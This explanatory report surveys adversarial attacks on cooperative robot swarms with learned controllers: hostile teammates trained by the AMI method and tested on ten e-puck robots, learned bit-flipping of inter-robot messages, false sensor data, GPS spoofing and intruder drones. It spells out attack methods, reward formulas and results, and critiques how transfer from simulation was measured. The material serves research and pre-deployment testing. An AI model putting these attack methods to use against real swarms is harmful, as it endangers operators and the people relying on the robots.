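# Adversarial attacks on physical robot swarms and how far simulated results carry over

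## Robot swarms, learned controllers and the ways they can be attacked

A robot swarm is a group of robots that act on local information and cooperate without one robot directing the rest. Even four drones carrying a parcel together count as a swarm. Engineers want swarms for search and rescue, surveillance and delivery jobs that are too big for a single robot. Since about 2020, researchers have been designing attacks that make cooperating robots fail. Nearly all of this work has been in simulation, and only a handful of the attacks have been tried on physical robots. Anyone planning to deploy a swarm therefore needs to know how well simulated results predict what an attack would do to real robots.

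### How the robots decide what to do

In a task called rendezvous, several robots scattered over a floor must gather at one point, but nobody tells them which point. Each robot can sense roughly where its neighbours are, and a rule called its policy, or controller, turns what it senses into wheel speeds.

A programmer can write the policy by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2018) uses a standard rule of this kind, the consensus protocol, as its yardstick:

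$$\dot{x}^i = -\sum_{j \in N(i)} (x^i - x^j)$$

Here $x^i$ is the position of robot $i$, the dot marks its velocity, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Each robot drives towards its neighbours, and moves faster the further away they are. A robot with one neighbour a metre to its east and another two metres to its north sets off north and somewhat east. An engineer can work out on paper how such a rule fails. For instance, if one robot breaks down and stops moving, the others eventually gather around it, as long as chains of neighbours connect all the robots.

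A learned policy is usually a neural network, and nobody writes its rule down. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) produces it by training several agents together, by trial and error, to raise a reward. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the usual formal model. At each step the world is in a true state $s$ that no robot sees in full. Every robot $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions, through a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The team as a whole then receives a single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions together. Training looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total

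$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the gathering robots the reward might be minus the sum of the distances between them. Because they share it, a robot that rolls off into an empty corner lowers the score of the whole team, and training pushes against that.

The dominant method, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is central training followed by decentralised execution. In many versions, a second network, the critic, receives the true positions of all the robots during training and estimates how good their joint action is. Each robot's policy receives only local information, and the developers remove the critic when they deploy the team. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that training normally takes place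 in a simulator because the central information is available there.

Once the robots are deployed in the real world, no part of the learned controller observes the whole group. The policies have also usually been trained only with cooperative teammates. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related weakness in the networks that estimate a team's total reward. These networks are trained on the assumption that every agent takes its best action, and their estimates go wrong when one doesn't. The paper's hypothesis, a reasonable starting point, is that the cooperation that makes such teams effective also makes them fragile when a single member fails.

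### Four routes of attack

An attacker can attack such a team through a hostile teammate, altered messages, false measurements or an outside robot. These routes differ mostly in what the attacker needs beforehand. In each case, the victims are the robots that still run their original policy during the attack.

A hostile teammate is a member of the swarm that the attacker controls, either by hijacking it or by entering it as a legitimate participant. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried this on ten small wheeled robots set to gather. They assume the attacker cannot alter what the victims sense, cannot choose which robot it controls, and has neither the victims' network weights nor their rewards. During the attack, the hostile robot acts on its own local observations like any other member. To train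 the attack, however, the attacker needs a simulator with the victims running in it and access to the simulator's full state.

The hostile robot then follows an adversarial policy, meaning learned behaviour that harms the victims only through actions the robot can physically take. This idea has its origin in simulation. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced it in two-player games between simulated robots, most of them humanoid. Their starting point is that developers usually freeze a policy before they deploy it, and a frozen victim is, from the attacker's side, just part of the surroundings. If $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the next state of the game from the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$, the two-player game collapses into a one-player problem:

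$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can now search for behaviour that beats the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the trained adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions without touching the runner and won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Training it took less than 3% as many time steps as training the runner. Strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or exerted no control at all won less than 1% of the time in this game. Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary's position from the runner by feeding it a constant value, and the runner won 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that the attack worked mainly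 through what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it. Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but running the same method again produced a new adversary that won by tripping the runner.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose games with a winner and a loser, because in a collaborative setting even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A swarm is collaborative, which arguably makes the problem worse. A loyal team gathers best when each robot trusts where the others are heading, so an attacker may be able to abuse that trust even when the controllers have no bug.

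Message tampering changes what the robots tell each other without altering the robots themselves. If the gathering robots broadcast their positions, a few altered bits may be enough to send a receiver to the wrong side of the floor. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023), Wu, Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who has already recorded the team's observations, messages and actions. The attacker uses the recordings to train a surrogate for each robot, a network that imitates its choices, and then develops the attack offline against the surrogates. This preparation does not require access to the robots' network weights or rewards, or any interaction with the environment. During the attack, however, the attacker has to read all the robots' observations and messages in real time and rewrite the messages before they arrive. The attack is also impossible where robots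 do not communicate, and Li and colleagues point out that many mainstream MARL methods assume they don't.

False data injection corrupts what a robot measures. Work on learned policies usually models it as a small error $\delta_i$ added to the observation $o_i$, with no component larger than a budget $\epsilon$. In one common form the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta_i} \; \pi\big(a_i^* \,\big|\, o_i + \delta_i\big) \quad \text{with every component of } \delta_i \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon,$$

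looking for the nudge that makes the robot's best action $a_i^*$ least likely. The usual methods for this need the network's gradients, and hence its weights or a good imitation of it. The attack that Lin and colleagues ran on a team in the game StarCraft II separates the requirements nicely. Finding out which wrong action would hurt the team most took only queries to the policy and its environment. Finding the false observation that elicits that action took the victim's parameters. With one agent's inputs corrupted, the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. White-box access, as researchers call knowledge of a policy's internals, remains a common assumption: *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it too, and adds sight of the global state.

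In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) argues that attackers can rarely get such access in the field: other drivers can influence what an autonomous car's camera sees, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

This objection mostly does not apply to a cruder kind of false measurement. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, assume an attacker who can falsify the GPS position of a single drone and knows the control algorithm, the planned trajectory and the location of an obstacle, but cannot read or change messages. The controllers are hand-written. In each cycle, a drone reads its sensors, sends its position and velocity to the others, computes distances and relative speeds from what it receives, and picks its own command. The false position therefore spreads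 through ordinary messages, and a drone whose own sensors work correctly can end up in a collision.

An outside robot can attack a swarm without access to its hardware, software or messages. In Jung, Ahad and colleagues' *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022), the attacker knows the mission and the swarm algorithm and flies its own drone close to the victims, preferably without touching them, since a crashed drone can't be used again. The attack exploits collision avoidance. A victim's controller adds up a pull towards the goal, a push away from any obstacle and a push away from the intruder, and a well-placed intruder can make the sum point at the obstacle.

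These routes overlap. A hijacked robot can send false messages as well as move badly, and a robot with a broken sensor may do the same harm without any attacker. Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it misbehaves in arbitrary ways, whether through fault or malice.

### What "black-box" does and does not rule out

Many of these attacks are called "black-box", which means only that the attacker lacks the victim's network weights. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such attackers usually still have either the training environment, in which they can train a substitute policy from scratch, or recorded observations and actions to imitate. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) uses imitation.

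In the hostile-agent experiments, attackers can run the victims themselves in a simulator for as many steps as training requires. Gleave and colleagues explicitly grant their attacker unlimited samples of the victim's actions. It is unclear who would have a runnable copy of a swarm's policy without access to its weights. The most likely candidate is the developer, and Li and colleagues offer their attack as a test to run before deployment. An outsider would first have to build an imitation of the policy. An attack trained on that imitation would then have to transfer twice, first to the original policy and then from simulation to hardware.

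Andam and colleagues describe attacks that require much less knowledge. One uses only the agents' observations. Another has no access to those observations and uses the number of agents and the size and numerical range of their inputs. Both assume that the attacker can inject errors into the robots' inputs, and the study leaves aside how an attacker would gain that ability. Knowledge and physical access are separate requirements, so an attack that needs very little of one may need a great deal of the other.

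### Moving an attack onto hardware

The simplest way to move a learned attack from simulation to real robots is direct transfer, which means running the policy on the robots with its parameters frozen. Li and colleagues used simulation to train the victims to gather and the adversary to disrupt them, then ran both on real robots without further training.

For an attack learned in simulation to work on real robots, three things must carry over. The first is the victims' behaviour, because the adversary was trained to exploit particular reactions. If real robots turn late or lose track of one another, those reactions may never occur, or the robots may fail to gather even without an attack. The second is the attacker's behaviour, since a hostile robot that swerves precisely in simulation has imperfect wheels in reality, like the other robots. The third is the physical interaction between them: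 how close one robot must come before another changes course, what happens when two collide, and which robots block others' view. This interaction can differ from the simulation even when the victims gather properly on their own and the attacker drives properly on its own, because neither trial tests it.

The attack routes depend on these conditions to different degrees. Flipping a bit changes a message in the same way in a simulator and over a radio link, so message tampering depends mainly on whether the victims react as they did in simulation. An outside robot can act only through movement and proximity, so its attack needs all of the conditions to carry over. The reality gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on physical robots, does not necessarily favour the defender, because a team already struggling with real sensors may be easier to disrupt.

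### Attack effect and transfer ratio

Comparing the two settings requires a score. *Multi-agent rendezvous in fluid flows via reinforcement learning* (2026) counts a gathering as successful when every pair of agents is within a set distance, and reports the share of runs from random starting conditions that succeed. This works well for a cooperative team, but if one robot attacks its teammates, the score should cover only the victims. Otherwise the hostile robot can reduce the success rate to zero by staying in a corner.

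The attack effect is the score without the attack minus the score with it, measured in the same setting:

$$E = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Jung and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to search for flaws. They run a mission with the attack drone and again without it, and attribute the difference in the victims' movements to the drone. They also ran one undisturbed delivery mission 100 times, found that it took 189.4 ± 5.8 time steps, and then set 400 steps as the threshold for failure.

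The transfer ratio divides the effect on hardware by the effect in simulation:

$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{hardware}}}{E_{\text{simulation}}}.$$

If the attack does harm in simulation, a ratio of 1 means that it harms the real team as much as the simulated one, a ratio of 0 means that it does no harm to the real team, and a ratio above 1 means that it does more harm on hardware than in simulation. Calculating the ratio requires measuring the team with and without the attack, both in simulation and on hardware. An invented example shows why all four measurements are needed.

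| Invented scores | Clean | Attacked | Attack effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Hardware | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, so the attack lost a quarter of its effect on real robots. The attacked score still fell from 60 in simulation to 50 on hardware, because the real robots were worse at the task even without the attack. Without the clean hardware runs, that lower score could be mistaken for a stronger attack. Comparing the new attack with a simpler baseline attack doesn't replace those runs, because it ranks the two attacks without measuring how much either one harms the swarm's performance.

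The ratio has two weaknesses. It compares points lost, but the invented attack removes 40% of the clean score in simulation and 37.5% on hardware, so measured as a proportion, the effect carried over almost fully. Which measure is better depends on whether a lost point means the same thing in both settings. Noise is the more serious problem, because hardware trials are slow and therefore few. Suppose that each hardware average in the example has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between them then has a standard error of $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, about 7, and a 95% interval for the hardware effect runs from roughly 16 to 44 points. Even if the simulated effect were known exactly, the ratio could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1.1. An experiment of that size would show that the attack harms real robots, but not whether the simulator had exaggerated the harm.

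## A hostile teammate among ten e-puck robots

In the gathering experiment by Li and colleagues, nine robots try to meet while a tenth, which can interfere only by driving, tries to stop them. The researchers, from Beihang University and several other institutions in China and Singapore, first posted the work in 2023, and the peer-reviewed journal *Neural Networks* published it in November 2025. They call the attack Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), after the idea in social psychology that a minority can sway a majority.

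AMI builds on the method of Gleave and colleagues, who kept the victim's policy fixed and rewarded an attacker for beating it. In a team, an attacker trained that way can do well just by withdrawing its own help. Li and colleagues saw this in a simulation where several agents each controlled some joints of a swimming robot that had to move in one direction. Under three older methods, the hostile agent only stopped cooperating, and the others still moved the robot in the right direction. Under AMI, the hostile agent moved in a way that led its teammates to turn the body clockwise, off course. AMI gets this result by giving the attacker an extra reward for changing what its teammates do.

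### How AMI trains the attacker

The victims first learn their task with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. Li and colleagues then freeze the victims' policies and train only the attacker and two helper networks, which the attacker does not need after training.

One helper model predicts each victim's next action from the state $s_t$, the attacker's current action $a^\alpha_t$ and the victims' current actions $\mathbf{a}^\nu_t$. It outputs a probability for every action that victim $i$ might take next. A training program can use these predictions to estimate how strongly the attacker's behaviour influences a victim's next action.

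An obvious way to reward influence is mutual information, which measures how much it helps to know the attacker's action when guessing the victim's next one:

$$I(a^\alpha_t;\, a^\nu_{i,t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t) = \underbrace{H(a^\nu_{i,t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t)}_{\text{minority influence}} \; \underbrace{-\, H(a^\nu_{i,t+1} \mid s_t, a^\alpha_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t)}_{\text{majority influence}}$$

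Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 0 bits if the victim's action is certain and 1 bit if it is a fair coin toss. Li and colleagues drop the term they call majority influence, because an attacker can raise it by adapting to the victims instead of making them adapt to the attacker.

A hypothetical example that ignores the state of the arena shows the problem. Suppose a victim turns left or right with equal probability, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker also moves at random, the mutual information is zero. If the attacker learns to anticipate and copy each turn, the mutual information rises to 1 bit, and the attacker receives a full bonus without changing the victim's behaviour. Minority influence is 1 bit in both cases, so copying does not increase a bonus based on it.

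In the same example, minority influence is at its maximum even though the attacker has no influence, because the term measures how unpredictable the victim is for any reason. The theory therefore gives a good reason to drop the majority term but a rather weak one to keep the minority term. The experiments are more convincing. On a simulated running robot, AMI with the majority term restored did worse than the method of Gleave and colleagues, which has no influence bonus. A bonus based on the full mutual information also often did worse than no bonus, and results got worse as its weight increased.

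Making the victims unpredictable is still a poor goal for an attacker, because a team that acts at random may not fail as badly as possible. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so maximising it is the same as pulling the victim's action probabilities towards a uniform distribution. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a particular target action that would be harmful if this victim took it now. This design choice is inspired by the formula but does not follow from it.

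The second helper, the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses these targets. It is a reinforcement learning agent trained on the attacker's reward, and at each step it proposes one action for every victim. The victims never receive these proposals, but the attacker gets more reward when the victims' actions are closer to the proposed ones. Because the oracle learns alongside the attacker, its targets adjust to what the attacker can bring about. In one StarCraft II battle, the oracle developed fairly definite targets for two victims that reacted strongly to the attacker, and much less definite ones for a victim that reacted less.

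The influence bonus adds up the results over all the victims:

$$I_t = \sum_i d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a^\alpha \sim \pi^\alpha}\big[\,p_\phi(a^\nu_{i,t+1} \mid s_t, \tilde a^\alpha, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t)\big],\; a^\tau_{i,t+1}\Big)$$

The predictor is $p_\phi$, the target for victim $i$ is $a^\tau_{i,t+1}$, and $d$ is higher the better the prediction matches the target. For robots with continuous wheel speeds, $d$ is the probability density that the predictor assigns to the target. The expectation averages over the actions $\tilde a^\alpha$ that the attacker might have taken under its current policy $\pi^\alpha$, which is how the method ignores majority influence. PPO then trains the attacker on

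$$r^{\text{AMI}}_t = r^\alpha_t + \lambda I_t,$$

where $r^\alpha_t$ rewards harm to the team's task and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the influence bonus. Each round of training runs a batch of simulated episodes, updates the predictor on what the victims did, updates the oracle, and finally updates the attacker.

With $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to that of Gleave and colleagues. Larger values help only up to a point. Li and colleagues suggest that a very large bonus makes training unstable, magnifies the predictor's errors, and makes the attacker focus too much on the next step. They set $\lambda$ to 0.003 in the gathering task, but this value is a poor guide to how much the bonus mattered, because the bonus's weight also depends on the scale of $d$.

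AMI counts as a black-box attack, but during training its predictor uses the full state and every victim's action at every step, and the reward for the gathering task is calculated from the positions of all ten robots. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack takes on the order of a million interactions with the victims, which might be impossible in the real world. They leave training against an imitation of the victims for future work.

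### Twelve simulated tasks

Before turning to robots, Li and colleagues tested AMI on six StarCraft II battles and six tasks from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark in which several agents share control of one simulated body. They compared it with three earlier ways of training a hostile policy. The first was the method of Gleave and colleagues. The second, from Xian Wu and co-authors' *Adversarial Policy Training Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), includes a module that predicts actions. The third, from Wenbo Guo and co-authors' *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* (2021), trains the attacker both to raise its own reward and to lower the victim's.

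All three methods originally targeted a single victim, so Li and colleagues adapted them to teams. They gave every method the same code base, network structure and attacker reward, and repeated the training with five random seeds. AMI produced the strongest attack in 10 of the 12 tasks.

In the StarCraft battles, one hostile unit misled the victims into splitting into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, so some faced the enemy's full force while the others were still on their way. The victims also stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. When the researchers put the attacker in each of nine positions in one battle, AMI was the best method in eight. It also beat the baselines against victims trained with QMIX, an algorithm that works quite differently from MAPPO. Using AMI to choose the harmful actions in Lin and colleagues' attack on observations made that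 attack stronger. Retraining the victims did not reliably protect them.

The advantage did not hold on one version of a four-legged robot called Ant, where no attack had much effect. Li and colleagues suggest that some tasks may be hard to attack because the attacker plays a minor part or the victims hardly respond to it. If that is right, gathering should be vulnerable, since every robot has to react to where the others are.

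### From the simulator to the arena

For the hardware test, Li and colleagues used ten e-puck2 robots, small two-wheeled research robots developed at EPFL in Switzerland, each with a Raspberry Pi added for computing power. The robots drove in a walled indoor arena two metres square. The researchers transferred the victims and attackers directly from simulation to the robots.

A motion-capture system tracked all ten robots, so they did not need their own sensors to find each other. The researchers used its measurements to calculate each robot's observation, which consisted of the distance to every other robot and the sines and cosines of the angles between them. The policy turned these numbers into speeds for the two wheels. This setup makes the transfer considerably easier, because robots could not lose a teammate behind another robot and errors in distance were presumably small. Robots could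 still slip, collide or respond late, so the test covers the part of the reality gap that comes from movement and contact, but it leaves out most of the part that comes from onboard sensing. Giving each robot its distance to all nine others also stretches the idea of local information.

The researchers ran ten trials per method. For each trial, a projector marked a new set of starting positions on the floor, and the researchers placed the robots on the marks by hand. Every attack in a trial started from the same positions, so the statistical test compares attacks in pairs that share a layout. Some layouts are surely easier to disrupt than others, and pairing keeps that variation from obscuring the difference between the attacks.

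The score is the attacker's reward, so a higher score means a stronger attack. The means, standard deviations and $t$ values below are from Li and colleagues, and the intervals are calculated from them.

| Attack on hardware | Mean score | Standard deviation | AMI's lead | Paired $t$ (9 degrees of freedom) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 47.59 | 4.53 | 5.65 | 7.08 | 3.8 to 7.5 |
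| Xian Wu and co-authors | 47.56 | 4.21 | 5.68 | 6.83 | 3.8 to 7.6 |
| Wenbo Guo and co-authors | 47.81 | 5.07 | 5.43 | 4.01 | 2.4 to 8.5 |
| AMI | 53.24 | 2.81 | – | – | – |

AMI beat the best baseline by 5.43 points on average. The paper reports this difference only as $p < 0.05$, but a $t$ value of 4.01 with ten pairs corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.003, which remains significant after correcting for three comparisons. AMI also had the highest score in simulation, so the top ranking carried over to the robots. The test accounts for variation between starting layouts, but if each method used a single trained attacker, the trials can't show how much retraining the attackers would change the result, and more trials with the same attackers would not help.

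Gleave and colleagues' attacker is in effect AMI with $\lambda$ set to zero, trained on the same reward with the same code. AMI's lead of 5.65 points over it is therefore good evidence that the influence bonus, with its predictor and oracle, made a difference on physical robots, though it is much harder to say what kind of difference.

### What the score measures

In the gathering task, the victims' reward is minus the sum of the distances between all pairs of robots, with a small penalty for large wheel commands. The attacker's reward drops the penalty and reverses the sign:

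$$r^\alpha = \sum_{i<j} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position of robot $i$. The sum includes the attacker's own distance from everyone else. An attacker can therefore raise its score by driving away, even if its nine teammates gather perfectly.

Its possible gain from this is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Ten robots form 45 pairs. Suppose they end up in two tight groups a fixed distance apart, so only pairs split between the groups add to the score.

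| Idealised outcome | Separated pairs among all ten robots | Separated pairs among the nine victims |
|---|---|---|
| All ten robots gather | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker leaves alone | 9 | 0 |
| One victim joins the attacker | 16 | 8 |
| Two victims join the attacker | 21 | 14 |

An attacker that leaves the group by itself earns 9 points per metre of separation without disturbing the victims. If it lures one victim away with it, the total rises to 16 points per metre, but half of that still comes from the attacker's own distance from the main group. A score that counted only distances between victims would show the difference clearly, giving 0 when the attacker leaves by itself and 8 when it takes a victim along.

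The robots' recorded paths suggest that the baselines produced something close to the second row. Under those attacks, no victim left the group once it had formed, but AMI could "occasionally" lure one away. In the run that Li and colleagues illustrate, a victim first joins the majority and then drives off towards the attacker. This is the most striking result of the experiment because the victim had already completed its task, and the attacker undid that using only its own movement. However, the paper doesn't report how many times this happened, and the number can't be worked out from the average score.

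The scores suggest that luring accounts for little of AMI's average lead. In the idealised case, one lured victim raises the score by 78%, whereas AMI's average was only 11% above that of the best baseline. Rare lurings could produce that average, but the lead would then be very uneven, with large gains in a few trials and none in the rest. If three trials out of ten had produced the entire 5.65-point lead over Gleave and colleagues' method, the standard deviation of the paired differences would be about 9 points. The reported $t$ value implies about 2.5, so AMI's lead was fairly steady from trial to trial. Either a victim was lured in nearly every trial, which is hard to reconcile with "occasionally", or most of the lead came from less dramatic behaviour.

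One possible explanation is that the attacker simply stayed further away. A decent argument against this is that the baselines trained on the same reward, so their training also favored keeping away. Their averages lie within 0.25 points of one another, so all three may have reached the highest reward available from doing so. The other possibility is that AMI made the victims gather later or less tightly. The nine victims form 36 pairs, so a slightly looser group would add noticeably to the total. That would be a real effect on the victims, though much milder than breaking up the group.

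The 5.43 points cannot be converted into a distance on the floor. Robots in a two-metre square can be at most 2.83 metres apart, so an attacker in the corner opposite nine tightly packed victims would score about 25 if the score were the sum of its final distances from them in metres. The baselines averaged about 48, so the score must cover more than the final positions or use a different unit.

Li and colleagues recognized a similar problem in StarCraft, where taking over one unit weakens an army even if the unit does nothing clever. To correct for this, they added an extra unit to the victims' side and gave that one to the attacker. They also judged the win rate too crude a measure, since two attacks can both reduce it to zero while one causes much heavier losses. The gathering task had neither an equivalent correction for the missing teammate nor a simple success rate. A count of the trials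 in which all nine victims ended up together would be just as crude, but it would show whether the attack stopped them from doing their job.

### The missing baseline without an attack

The reported hardware statistics cover four attacks but no trials with ten loyal robots, so there is no clean score for comparison. The attack effect on hardware is therefore unknown, and so is the transfer ratio. The 5.43 points are still a valid difference between two attack effects, because subtracting one attacked score from another cancels out the clean score. But the relative size of that difference depends on the missing clean score.

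If ten loyal robots would have scored 40 on this scale, perhaps because the score includes the time they spend driving towards each other, the best baseline attack added about 8 points and AMI about 13, making AMI about 70% more harmful. If they would have scored 10, the two attacks added about 38 and 43 points, and AMI was only 14% more harmful. Both scores for the loyal robots are invented, but the published results are compatible with either.

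All the baselines in the experiment are learned attacks. Another comparison, almost as informative and very easy to add, would have been a hostile robot with a hand-written rule that sends it to the furthest corner and keeps it there. If this robot also scored about 48, the three older methods would have learned nothing more than to stay away, and only AMI's extra points would need machine learning to explain them. The test would also show how the victims respond to a teammate that stays away. Under the consensus protocol, they would all drive to it and the attack would fail. Learned victims trained only with cooperative teammates may wait for it instead.

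### In what sense the attack was the first

The abstract, including the journal version, calls AMI "the first successful attack against real-world robot swarms". The main text of an earlier version makes a narrower claim, that to the best of its authors' knowledge this was the first demonstration of an adversarial policy in the real world. The gathering experiment clearly demonstrates an adversarial policy on physical robots.

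The broader claim is harder to defend. Researchers had already put malicious robots into physical teams, for instance to test defences against false reports, and sending teammates false reports is an attack in the ordinary sense of the word. The claim is true only if "attack" means a learned attack that works through movement alone, against robots whose controllers were also learned.

AMI was "successful" in that it beat three other attacks on a score that all of them were trained to maximise. The only evidence that it stops the victims from gathering is that it occasionally lured a robot away, and in the illustrated case the rest of the group stayed together. How many robots an operator can lose depends on the job. A search team of nine might manage with eight, but four drones carrying a parcel may not be able to spare one.

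Repeating the experiment with the missing controls would take some work. The instructions released with Li and colleagues' code cover training victims and running attacks in StarCraft and Multi-Agent MuJoCo, but not the gathering task. The paper does give the reward, the observations and the main training settings, so another laboratory with ten e-pucks and a motion-capture system could rebuild the test. It would need only ten more trials, with a loyal tenth robot, to measure the attack's effect on hardware.

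## Altered messages between robots in the Robotarium

Wu and colleagues at Georgia Tech attacked only the messages between robots, leaving the robots themselves uncompromised. They presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023. The robots exchange 16-bit messages, and the attacker intercepts each one, reads it and chooses which bits to flip before passing it on. Training produced the message code along with the rest of the controller, so the attacker cannot look up what each bit means and has to learn which flips do damage.

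### Three tasks that run on messages

In a task called predator-capture-prey, three robots can see the whole scene and two capture robots can't see any other robot. The capture robots have to catch a moving prey using only the three messages they receive at each step, 48 bits in all.

In partially observable predator-prey, four predators each see the prey only within a certain distance, and a predator that spots it can tell the others. In speaker-listener, a speaker knows which of three coloured goals a listener has to reach, while the listener knows where all three are but not which one is right.

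Each task has two scores, a reward based on the distance to the target and a count of "collisions" with it. The robots are meant to touch the target, so a successful attack lowers the collision count.

### Learning the attack from recordings

The attacker uses its recordings of the team to train a surrogate $\pi^{\text{surr}}_j$ for every victim $j$. The surrogate imitates the victim by giving high probability to the action $a_j$ that the victim took after observing $v_j$ and receiving the messages $m_j$. Because the attack relies on how the surrogates react to small changes, Wu and colleagues add a little random noise to the recorded inputs so that the surrogates also respond realistically to nearby inputs.

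The attacker doesn't know the team's reward, so it has to infer one from the surrogates:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log \pi^{\text{surr}}_j(a_j \mid v_j, m_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of victims. An action that the surrogate expects with 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the sum, and an action it expects with 1% probability adds 4.6. The attacker therefore earns most when the victims do things they would normally almost never do. The justification comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works out rewards from observed behaviour. In one version of that theory, behaviour becomes exponentially more likely the more reward it earns, so the logarithm of a probability can stand in for the missing reward.

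However, an unusual action isn't necessarily harmful. A predator that nearly always passes an obstacle on the left would lose little by passing on the right, yet this formula gives the attacker a large reward for causing the switch. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with their hostile e-puck and addressed it by adding an oracle trained on the real task reward, which an eavesdropper doesn't have.

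Next, a critic $Q_\phi$ learns to estimate how much $R_{\text{adv}}$ will build up after the victims take a given set of actions. Its training target is

$$y = R_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}(v', a'),$$

where $v'$ is what the robots observe one step later, $a'$ is what the surrogates would then do, $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a separate copy of the critic used to compute targets, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. All this happens offline. The recordings contain only what the team did when nobody was disturbing it, so the critic has to extrapolate to the strange actions that the attacker wants to provoke. Extrapolation of this kind is a well-known weak spot of learning from a fixed set of recordings.

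The last network is the attacker itself. It takes in all the observations and messages and outputs a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for every bit, where 1 means "flip it". Flipping is all or nothing, but training a network requires knowing what a slightly larger $\delta$ would do. Wu and colleagues get around this by writing the altered message as

$$M_{\text{adv}} = \delta\,(1 - M) + (1 - \delta)\,M,$$

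where $M$ is the original bit. With $\delta = 0$ the bit stays as it was and with $\delta = 1$ it becomes its opposite. An invented four-bit message shows what happens in between.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message $M$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker's output $\delta$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Altered message $M_{\text{adv}}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

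The message 1011 has become 0010, with the first and last bits flipped. The slope of $M_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to $\delta$ is $1 - 2M$, which is +1 for an original 0 and −1 for an original 1. Raising $\delta$ slightly therefore always moves the bit towards its opposite. The training program can follow that small movement through the surrogates, to see how the victims' actions would change, and then through the critic, to see how much the attacker would gain. It adjusts the attacker to increase

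$$Q_\phi(v, a_{\text{adv}}) - \alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $a_{\text{adv}}$ are the actions the surrogates take on the altered messages, $\bar\delta$ is the average of the flip values and $\alpha$ sets the price of a flip. The price is zero for the first 3,000 training episodes and then rises steadily. This produces a whole series of attackers, from ones that flip bits freely to ones that use them sparingly.

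### Learned flips against random flips

The baseline attack flips the same number of bits at random. In simulation, the learned attack left the team with a lower reward and fewer collisions than the baseline did at every number of flips, though the difference was smaller when only a few bits could be flipped. In predator-prey, random flips had almost no effect at any number, because the predators can also see for themselves. Under the learned attack, predators ignored prey that they could see.

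Wu and colleagues also calculated the drop in each score per flipped bit, dividing by 3 when an attack flipped fewer than three bits. They included a white-box version of the attack, trained on the victims' real policies and rewards.

| Loss per flipped bit (simulation) | White-box attack | Attack from recordings | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey, reward | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
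| Predator-capture-prey, collisions | 4.60 | 4.58 | 0.96 |
| Predator-prey, reward | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Predator-prey, collisions | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| Speaker-listener, reward | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Speaker-listener, collisions | 41.56 | 31.38 | 13.68 |

In the two predator tasks, working from recordings barely weakened the attack. This largely resolves the concern about the inferred reward, at least for tasks like these, where most unusual actions are presumably bad. In speaker-listener, the attack lost about a quarter of its strength.

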